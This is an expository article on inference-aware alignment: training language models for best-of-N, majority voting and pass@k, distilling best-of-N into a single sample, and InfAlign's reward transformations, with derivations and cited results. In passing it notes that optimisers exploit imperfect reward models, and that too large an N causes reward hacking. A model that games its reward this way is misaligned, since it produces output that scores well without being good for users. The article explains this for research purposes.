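# Inference-aware alignment: training a language model for the way it will be sampled

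## Why the number of samples matters to training

Inference-aware alignment is a family of methods for training language models. The developer decides in advance how the finished model will produce its answers, for instance by drawing several responses and keeping the best one, and then trains the model so that this whole process works well. Ordinary training improves the quality of a single response, but a model that gives better single answers can give worse results when a system draws eight of them. Inference-aware alignment is part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a network that merely continues text into one that answers questions usefully, and it uses mostly the same techniques.

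### The standard objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Post-training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a model already trained on example answers to follow instructions.

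Nobody can write down human preferences as a formula, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method in detail. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ such that the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If one response scores one point higher than the other, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the gap between scores matters, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a check of the final answer, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.

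Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy to earn a high score without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the policy moves from its starting point to increase reward. Training limits this movement because the reward model only approximates what people want, and without a limit the optimiser tends to find responses that score well without being good.

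This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in the standard notation:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is called an exponential tilt because it multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a version of the proof, in which $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

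Suppose the reference gives a good response (reward 1) 10% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. With $\beta=0.5$, the tilt multiplies the good response's weight by $e^2\approx7.4$, which raises its share to about 45%. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$ and the share passes 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any $\beta$. Conversely, any target policy that uses only responses the reference can produce is the tilt of the reference under some reward function. Choosing a reward is therefore a way of choosing a policy, and much of the later theory relies on this.

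Since reward scores have no absolute meaning, developers usually report a win rate. A judge compares one response from each of two policies, and the first policy's win rate is its average result, with a tie counting as half a win. A policy scores 0.5 against itself. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a related quantity, the calibrated reward of a single response, as that response's win rate against fresh responses from the reference policy. It runs from 0 to 1 whatever the scale of the raw scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the win rate is the right measure for theory too, because expected true reward may mean little in practice and people already train and test reward models using pairwise comparisons.

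### Using more than one response

Everything above concerns a single sample from the policy, but a deployed system can draw more than one. An inference-time procedure is whatever turns a policy's samples into the delivered output.

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses and returns the one that a verifier scores highest, where the verifier can be a reward model or an exact test. Majority voting also draws several responses, but it returns the most common final answer, breaking ties at random. It needs no verifier, but the answers must be short enough that different responses can give the same one, such as the number at the end of a calculation.

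Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent responses is correct. It suits tasks in which the system can recognise success and try again, such as writing code that must pass tests. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* that best-of-N with a perfect verifier achieves exactly pass@N. With a flawed verifier it achieves less, because the verifier may choose an incorrect response over a correct one. For graded rewards, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the expected highest reward among $k$ responses.

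### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy A always solves half of a large set of problems and never solves the other half, while policy B has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt. A developer who compares single responses will choose A. But extra attempts don't help A, because it always fails the same problems, whereas B misses a problem only if all $k$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $0.7^k$.

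| Attempts $k$ | Policy A, pass@k | Policy B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The ranking reverses with as few as two attempts. The win rate also reverses. With a judge that knows the correct answers, A beats B 60% of the time when each gives a single response, but only 28% of the time when each gives its best of eight.

The procedure for choosing the final answer matters as well as the number of samples. Under majority voting, B's score depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If the wrong 70% is spread over many different answers, the correct answer usually gets the most votes, and B approaches a perfect score as the number of votes increases. If the wrong 70% all falls on the same answer, B's score drops to about 10% with nine votes and falls further with more. Policy A scores 50% in both cases.

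Ordinary training favours A because it weights improvements by their effect on pass@1. Raising the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% adds 0.4 to that problem's pass@1 but only 0.004 to its pass@8, which was already above 0.99. Raising the success rate on another problem from zero to 5% adds 0.05 to its pass@1 and 0.34 to its pass@8. Training on single responses therefore gives the first change eight times the weight of the second, even though the second is far more useful to a system with eight attempts.

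The reversal also appears in measurements. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. All versions shared the first two passes over the training data before their training diverged. The version trained with the standard loss solved 15.8% of problems with one attempt and 59.8% with 64, while the version trained with a loss designed for 64 attempts solved 13.5% and 67.6%. The reported standard errors are around two points, so the drop at one attempt is barely distinguishable from noise, but the gain at 64 is less likely to be noise. These results cover one small model on one benchmark, so judging whether ordinary training generally narrows what repeated attempts can solve requires the larger body of evidence on pass@k.

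### Optimising what the procedure delivers

A procedure such as best-of-N is a map $\mathcal{T}$ from one probability distribution over responses to another. It takes a policy $\pi$ to $\mathcal{T}_\pi$, the distribution of delivered outputs. In the example with a perfect verifier, best-of-N maps a success probability $p$ to $1-(1-p)^N$. Users see only samples from $\mathcal{T}_\pi$, so training should choose the $\pi$ that makes $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ good. When the system delivers one plain sample, $\mathcal{T}_\pi = \pi$ and this objective reduces to the ordinary one.

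Balashankar and colleagues turn this into an objective by replacing reward with the inference-time win rate, in which both policies go through the same procedure before the judge compares them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; W_r^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi\succ\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty here applies to $\pi$, not to $\mathcal{T}_\pi$, so selecting among many samples can move the delivered text further from the reference than the penalty measures. This matters when the reward model is unreliable.

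Other formulations differ mainly in what they score. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) maximises the expected value of a function $f(x,y_1,\dots,y_k)$ of the whole batch. Setting $f$ to the average reward gives ordinary training, the maximum reward gives pass@k, and the reward of the most common answer gives majority voting. Scoring the batch avoids a problem with the map, which under pass@k has no response to return when every attempt fails. Ousherovitch and Tewari, who use a map, handle that case by adding an artificial "failure" output to the possible responses.

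Tang and colleagues describe a trade-off in deciding whether to train for a particular sampling procedure. Training that ignores the procedure avoids specialising too early, but may leave part of the procedure's benefit unused. Policy B shows the risk of specialising, since it is the better choice for a system that makes eight attempts but a poor one for a user who gets a single answer.

### Where the idea came from

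Two groups at Google gave the idea its current names in December 2024. Chow and colleagues introduced "inference-aware fine-tuning" and developed it for best-of-N, with one family of algorithms that imitates expert answers and another that learns from reward. They separate the verifier's score, which selects the response, from the true reward, which training is meant to raise. Balashankar and colleagues introduced "inference-aware alignment", or InfAlign, and proved that their objective has the same solution as a standard RLHF problem with a suitably transformed reward. Chow and colleagues focus mostly on problems with correct answers, while InfAlign grew out of preference tuning, where the evidence is a judge's choice between two responses.

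Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, trace the underlying objective to earlier work on program synthesis, the task of generating a program from a specification. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write programs in Karel, a small teaching language, from five pairs of input and output grids. A synthesiser can run its candidates and discard those that contradict the examples, so Bunel and colleagues optimised the expected reward of "a bag of C programs" from which the system keeps the best. When rewards are 0 or 1, this expected reward is one minus the $C$-th power of the failure probability, which is pass@k with $k = C$. They expected this objective to make the model capable of "hedging its bets".

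Their results already show the reversal. Supervised training put a correct program first for 71.9% of problems and somewhere in the top 50 for 86.4%. Reinforcement learning on single-program correctness raised the top-1 figure to 75.7% but lowered the top-50 figure to 83.5%, and its leading candidates were near-copies of one program, padded with moves that cancel out. The bag objective reached 76.2% and 85.9%, recovering most of the lost breadth without lowering top-1 accuracy, although supervised training stayed slightly ahead at 50. (The candidates came from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial programs at each step, so these figures are not strictly pass@k.) They also recognized a weakness in the objective. It assumes that the system can identify a correct program whenever the bag contains one, but a wrong program may happen to fit all five examples.

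### Neighbouring practices

Two other lines of work use the same vocabulary and are easy to mistake for inference-aware training. We can reuse policy B, with its 30% success rate, as the reference model.

A developer can improve the inference procedure without changing the model. Drawing eight responses and checking them raises B from 30% to 94%. The developer can also improve the verifier or the rule for choosing among candidates, or tune the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. Chow and colleagues found, with Google's small Gemma 2B model on MATH, that harder problems need both a higher temperature and more samples. They consider such tuning limited, though it takes few resources. Sriraman and Block study best-of-N as a procedure of this kind. They call it "inference-time alignment", which, unlike inference-aware alignment, doesn't train the policy.

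Distillation trains the model to reproduce the procedure's output in a single sample. An ideally distilled B would answer correctly 94% of the time with one sample, using an eighth of the generation compute. Formally, the new policy $\pi$ should match $\mathcal{T}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, and the deployed system then uses $\pi$ without any procedure.

Inference-aware training keeps the procedure in place at deployment, so the model still draws the eight samples. It looks for the $\pi$ with the best $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ and accepts a weaker single response if the batch improves. Ousherovitch and Tewari distinguish their method from BoNBoN, a distillation method for best-of-N, on this basis, but note that both calculate a sample's marginal value to the selection in the same way. In *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) place inference-aware methods at the intersection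 of two larger fields, one that uses more computation with a fixed model and one that trains models to reason.

To show that inference-aware training helps, an experiment has to compare two models under the same inference procedure, with the same number of samples, where only one model had that procedure in its training objective. If a single model does better with best-of-32 than with one response, the gain comes from the procedure. Showing that a distilled model beats its reference with one response each does not show how the two would compare with 32 each.

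## Best-of-N sampling and distilling it into a single sample

An exact formula describes how best-of-N sampling changes a model's output distribution, and it is simplest when written in terms of the calibrated reward. It also explains why best-of-N is hard to improve on when a judge compares single outputs, and it provides a training target for a model meant to reach the same quality with one sample.

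### What selection does to the distribution

If no two responses to a prompt have the same raw score and each response has a very small probability, the calibrated reward $u$ of a response is the share of reference responses that score lower. A response drawn from the reference policy has a 10% chance of landing in the bottom tenth and a 50% chance of landing in the bottom half, so $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Balashankar and colleagues point out that this holds for every prompt, reward model and reference policy, so the same calculation applies to all of them.

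Best-of-N draws $N$ independent values of $u$ and keeps the largest. The largest is below $u$ only if all $N$ are, which happens with probability $u^N$, and differentiating gives the density $N u^{N-1}$. In terms of responses,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y\mid x)=N\,u(x,y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

With $N=4$, best-of-N sampling makes the very best responses four times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 250 times less likely.

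The win rate against the reference is the average of $u$ under this density:

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

A counting argument gives the same answer. Put the $N$ candidates together with the one response from the opponent, and each of the $N+1$ is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins one time in $N+1$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ under best-of-N, this comes to

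$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| $N$ | Win rate against the reference | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 |

Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 raises the win rate by 14 points, but quadrupling it again to 64 adds only about four more.

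### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. The exact probability of delivering $y$ is $F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that a reference response scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. When every response is very unlikely, this expression reduces to the density above.

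Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better output almost every time, but this only doubles its probability, so the true divergence is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The win rate stops at 0.75 because the reference also produces the better output half the time, and those comparisons are ties. Tasks with a right answer behave the same way. If a model is correct 30% of the time, selection by an exact checker can never move it more than $\log(1/0.3)\approx1.20$ nats, however many samples the system draws.

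Beirami and colleagues also show that if no response has probability above $\delta$, the formulas overstate the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ and the win rate by at most $(n-1)\delta/2$. For long open-ended answers, $\delta$ is tiny, so the formulas are accurate. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the KL formula was already loose at about 20 samples with Gemma 9B, one of Google's open models. Because the KL formula never understates the divergence, published curves that used it made best-of-N look slightly worse than it is.

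### Why best-of-N is close to the best possible trade

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) finds the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference. Because the win rate is the average of $u$, this is ordinary RLHF with $u$ as the reward. The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{cu}$, where $c$ depends on the permitted divergence.

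Best-of-N comes very close to the optimal policy. The gap in win rate is widest at $N=2$, where their formulas give 67.6% for the optimal policy and 66.7% for best-of-2. At $N=4$ the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at $N=16$ they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The policies are close because best-of-N multiplies reference probabilities by a factor proportional to $u^{N-1}=e^{(N-1)\log u}$, and $\log u$ is almost equal to $u-1$ near the top of the range. For large $N$, nearly all the delivered responses lie there. Chow and colleagues use this approximation when they replace the exact best-of-N weight with an exponential one that is easier to differentiate.

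Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with a procedure that keeps sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4 (0.64 nats), the threshold procedure has a win rate of about 74%, against 80% for best-of-4. With an average of four draws it reaches 87.5%, but its divergence rises to 1.39 nats. Best-of-N is therefore nearly optimal in win rate for a given KL divergence, but it does not achieve the highest win rate for an average of four samples.

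The result also depends on KL divergence being a good measure of unwanted change, and Gui and colleagues doubt that it always is. In their experiments, the average length of responses changed a great deal, but the estimated KL did not reflect this. Best-of-N has the practical advantage that it never estimates the divergence, so it cannot exploit errors in the estimate. The calculation also assumes that responses are judged by the same reward used to select them. Sriraman and Block prove that a well-chosen $N$ remains optimal for win rate when the reward model is imperfect, although too large an $N$ still leads to reward hacking.

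### Best-of-N as an RLHF problem

The exponential form of the weight gives best-of-N a second description. Comparing

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y\mid x)=N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((N-1)\log u(x,y)\big)$$

with the solution of the standard RLHF objective, one sees that they match when the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta=1/(N-1)$. Best-of-4 is exactly what ideal RLHF would produce with the logarithm of the calibrated reward and $\beta=1/3$, and best-of-16 is the same with $\beta=1/15$. Choosing $N$ amounts to choosing how strongly to hold the policy near the reference.

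Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived this equivalence in *BOND*, with a small correction for responses that the model may draw more than once. They pointed out that, because of the logarithm, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the objective as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. The objective therefore mostly discourages bad responses and does little to separate good ones from excellent ones. Like the calibrated reward, it depends only on how the responses rank. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that both properties make the objective harder to exploit than a raw score.

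### Training one sample to resemble the best of N

Distillation moves the extra sampling into training by fitting a policy $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}$. The obvious approach is to generate $N$ responses per prompt and fine-tune on the winners, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models in 2023. With unlimited data, this minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\|\pi_\theta)$ and recovers best-of-N exactly. In practice the policy learns slowly because every response except the winner is discarded, and Gui and colleagues saw only marginal gains over the reference. Three groups published better methods in June and July 2024. All three target the same policy, and so the logarithm of the calibrated reward, but they differ in the loss and in the samples they need.

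BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, uses the loser as well. For each prompt it takes the best response $y_b$ and the worst response $y_w$ out of $n$ reference samples and minimises

$$-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_b)+(1-\alpha)\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k\Big)^2,$$

averaged over prompts and samples. The constant comes from the density. Best-of-n raises the log-probability of $y_b$ relative to $y_w$ by $(n-1)(\log u_b-\log u_w)$, and the average of $\log u_b-\log u_w$ over draws is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$. For $n=8$ the target gap is about 18 nats, and there is no $\beta$ to tune. The loss pushes every pair towards this average, whatever the actual distance between its two responses. The first term is there because the second controls only a ratio: a model can satisfy it by making both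 responses less likely, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. For a given change in length or KL, BoNBoN had a higher win rate than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and a close variant called IPO. DPO trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Where DPO and IPO matched BoNBoN's win rate, their responses were nearly twice as long. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments show how well BoNBoN imitates selection by that model but don't test whether people prefer its responses.

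Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$. Reversing the sign turns this into a quantity to maximise, and they prove that it is never smaller than

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log F(r(y))\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $F(r(y))$ is the share of reference responses that score below $y$, which is $u$ when there are no ties. Dividing by $N-1$ gives the RLHF problem with reward $\log u$ once more. The method needs a set of scored reference responses for each prompt to estimate $F$, which the developer can generate once, before training. Since $N$ appears only as a multiplier, imitating best-of-100 takes no more samples than imitating best-of-4. In their tests on 5,000 prompts, estimates of $F$ from 250 samples were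 statistically indistinguishable from estimates based on 600, and 32 samples per prompt were enough for competitive results.

Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, and their method, variational best-of-N, produced half of the points on the frontier between reward and KL among the trained models. They then trained a model to imitate best-of-100 on Reddit summaries and scored it with a larger, separate reward model, which makes this a stronger test than BoNBoN's. Variational best-of-N beat ordinary RLHF at low sampling temperatures and roughly equalled it at high ones. It came closer to actual best-of-N than any other trained model but did not match it. In the one example they print with scores, the summary from ordinary RLHF scored 4.59, the distilled model's scored 6.79 and the one from actual best-of-100 scored 9.18.

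Each direction of the divergence has a typical failure. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\|\pi_\theta)$ makes the policy cover everything best-of-N might return, and it can spread too widely. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$ favours the most probable outputs and can collapse onto a few. BOND, by Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a weighted sum of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

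$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}).$$

The first part is fine-tuning on winners, and the second is reinforcement learning on the estimated quantile. On news summaries, weighting the two parts equally reduced both divergences, and the policy's reward quantile rose about as much as it did with the second part alone.

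The first part needs samples from best-of-N itself, which take more compute to generate as $N$ grows. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly. Choosing the best of two winners, each of them the best of two, is the same as choosing the best of four, so $M$ rounds of distilling best-of-2 amount to distilling best-of-$2^M$. Their practical version, J-BOND, keeps an "anchor" policy that slowly follows the policy in training. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor, fine-tunes on the better anchor response, and penalises the policy's own response by $\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses. The value $\log 16$ makes the expected penalty match the ideal reward $\log u$ for a response of median quality. Such a response loses to both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is $\tfrac14\log16=\log2$,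 and the ideal reward at $u=0.5$ is $-\log2$.

With Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four regularisation strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Because the anchor keeps moving, $N$ no longer limits the drift, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

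### After 2024

On Google's PaLM-2 S, Balashankar and colleagues later compared BOND and BoNBoN with ordinary RLHF that uses $u$ itself as the reward. With one response per prompt, RLHF with the calibrated reward $u$ gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL on two dialogue tasks and a similar one on summaries. In theory, $u$ and $\log u$ lead to win rates within a percentage point of each other, so the choice between them probably explains little of the difference. Balashankar and colleagues credit the calibration, which they compute from 100 reference responses per prompt.

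*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to live voice conversation, where a system cannot start speaking while it waits for several complete candidates. It takes the lowest-scoring turns from real dialogues, samples alternatives, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-valued candidates. Its choice of data is similar to BoNBoN's, but it scores candidates with a model that predicts outcomes over several time horizons instead of a single reward.

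Distillation does not always recover the benefit of selection. *FASTER* (2026), which studies action-selection policies rather than language models, tried distilling the best of $N$ candidate actions into one policy and found that this performed substantially worse than the paper's own method of filtering candidates early. The paper attributes the result to the function that scored the actions, which was still changing during training and so kept changing the distilled policy's target. This is less of a concern for a language model trained against a fixed reward model.

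Successful distillation lets a developer draw one sample per request instead of $N$, but *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round can make the new model only as good as best-of-N of the old one. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) observes that BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-N all assume a single response per request. A developer may want to sample the distilled model several times, however. Sampling a perfect copy of best-of-4 four times and keeping the best response would equal best-of-16 of the reference. Another policy equally far from the reference might do better with the same four samples, and Balashankar and colleagues find that the logarithm is no longer close to optimal when the model is sampled several times.

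## Transforming the reward to fit the sampling procedure

A developer who plans to sample the trained model several times per prompt can train on a better reward than $\log u$ or the calibrated reward $u$. InfAlign, by Balashankar and colleagues, is a framework for finding one. It leaves the RLHF training loop unchanged except for the reward given to each response.

### A suitable reward always exists

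InfAlign maximises $W_r^{\mathcal T}(\pi\succ\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with both policies sampled through the same procedure $\mathcal T$.

The first result is a lemma that, for any procedure, reward model, reference policy and $\beta$, ordinary RLHF with some transformed reward $\mathcal R$ solves this problem. This follows because any policy that produces only responses the reference can produce is the reference tilted by some reward. For the solution $\pi^*$, that reward is $\mathcal R=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

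This is less helpful than it sounds, because writing $\mathcal R$ down in this way requires knowing $\pi^*$ already. What the lemma does establish is that a developer can keep an existing RLHF solver and look only for the right reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives two conditions that the reward and the policy must satisfy together:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathcal R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \mathcal R(x,y)=\frac{\partial\, W_r^{\mathcal T}(\pi\succ\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)}{\partial\pi(y\mid x)}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi^*}.$$

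By the second equation, a response's reward is the rate at which the win rate rises when the policy produces that response slightly more often. With plain sampling, this rate is $u$. Under best-of-N, a response's reward depends on what else the policy tends to produce, because a good response adds nothing to a batch that already contains a better one. The reward and the policy therefore depend on each other.

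Solving the pair by repeatedly fixing one and updating the other is infeasible for a real language model. Making one response more likely changes the chance that the procedure delivers every other response, so the derivative is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that sum has more than $10^{400}$ terms. Balashankar and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the alternation would reach the optimum even if each step could be computed.

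Without the KL penalty, plain sampling and best-of-N would have the same solution, a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, and the reward would not need to be transformed. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference, and transformations differ only in how they direct that movement. Balashankar and colleagues apply the penalty to $\pi$ rather than to the delivered outputs because the same model will also be used for other tasks under other procedures. They note that if the penalty applied to the delivered outputs, a change of variables would turn the problem back into standard alignment.

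### Why a toy model is enough

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses in a batch. Balashankar and colleagues define a wider class of such procedures, which they call calibrated. A procedure is calibrated if

$$\mathcal T_\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\;g\big(\mathcal C_{r,\pi}(x,y)\big),$$

where $\mathcal C_{r,\pi}(x,y)$ is the share of $\pi$'s own responses that $y$ beats, and $g$ is a function that stays the same for every model, prompt and reward. Best-of-N has $g(u)=u^{N-1}$, and plain sampling has a constant $g$. Worst-of-N, which models an attacker who keeps the lowest-scoring response, also belongs to the class.

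For these procedures, the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is the same for every language model and every reward model. To see why, suppose the developer trains on $\Phi(u)$, some function of the calibrated reward. Under the reference policy $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$, so under the trained policy $u$ has the density

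$$f(u)=\frac{e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{\Phi(v)/\beta}\,dv}.$$

This expression doesn't depend on the text or the scale of the raw scores. Let $F(u)$ be the probability that a response from the trained policy has a calibrated reward of at most $u$. $F$ converts a response's rank among the reference's responses into its rank among the trained policy's responses, and the sampling procedure acts on the second rank. The win rate and the divergence therefore depend only on $\Phi$, $\beta$ and $g$.

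A developer can therefore compare transformations on an artificial language model whose responses are numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, with each response's reward equal to the number itself. Each comparison requires computing a numerical integral instead of training a model.

### Best-of-N worked through

The best of $N$ draws from the trained policy falls below $u$ with probability $F(u)^N$. The best of $N$ draws from the reference has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the first over the second gives the chance that the trained policy loses, so

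$$W^{\mathrm{BoN}}=1-N\int_0^1F(u)^N\,u^{N-1}\,du .$$

Take $\Phi(u)=\log u$, the reward behind the distillation methods of 2024. The density is then proportional to $u^{1/\beta}$, which gives $F(u)=u^M$ with $M=1+1/\beta$, and

$$W^{\mathrm{BoN}}=1-N\int_0^1u^{MN+N-1}\,du=1-\frac{N}{MN+N}=\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

A policy trained on $\log u$ behaves like best-of-$M$ sampling from the reference, so the best of $N$ draws from it is equivalent to the best of $MN$ reference draws. Its odds of beating the best of $N$ reference draws are therefore $M$ to 1 for any $N$. With $\beta=1/3$, the win rate is 80% whether $N$ is 1, 4 or 1000.

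Other transformations do better at the same divergence. The next table shows the results of Balashankar and colleagues' formulas for three rewards, with $\beta$ chosen for each so that the divergence is 0.64 nats. The middle columns show the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability under the reference model.

| Reward | Top response | Median response | 10th percentile | Win rate, one response | Win rate, best of 4 |
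|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log u$ | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 80% | 80% |
| $u$ | 5.0 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 80% | 83% |
| $e^{10u}$ | 14.5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 74% | 90% |

The logarithmic reward uses much of its divergence to make bad responses rare. This matters when the user sees a single draw, but if the system keeps the best of four, a bad draw does little harm as long as one of the others is good. The exponential reward leaves the lower half of the distribution at nearly half its original probability and uses the rest of the divergence to make the best responses more likely. It raises the probability of only the best 15% of responses, while the logarithmic reward raises that of the best 37%. With a single sample, the exponential reward's win rate is six points lower than the logarithmic reward's.

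For very large $N$, the win rate depends only on the first of those middle columns. If training makes the very best responses $d$ times as likely, the win rate tends to $d/(d+1)$, which is 80%, 83% and 94% for the three rewards. A sharper transformation can make $d$ arbitrarily large at a fixed divergence by favouring a smaller fraction of top responses, so the best transformation depends on $N$.

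The optimal transformation for best-of-N comes from the coupled equations, which on the toy model reduce to

$$\Phi(u)=-N^2\int_u^1F(v)^{N-1}v^{N-1}\,dv,\qquad f(u)\propto e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}.$$

The slope of $\Phi$ at $u$ is $N\cdot F(u)^{N-1}\cdot Nu^{N-1}$. The first factor is $N$ because any of the $N$ draws may be the one that improves. The improvement counts only if the other $N-1$ draws are worse, which has probability $F(u)^{N-1}$, and it changes the result only if the opponent's best response is at about the same level, which has density $Nu^{N-1}$. For $N=1$ the slope is 1 everywhere, so $\Phi$ is $u$ up to a constant. For $N=4$ and a policy like the one in the table's last row, the slope is 16 at the top and about 0.025 at the median. The slope of $\log u$ is $1/u$, so the logarithm gives the most weight to improvements near the bottom, where they are least likely to change the result.

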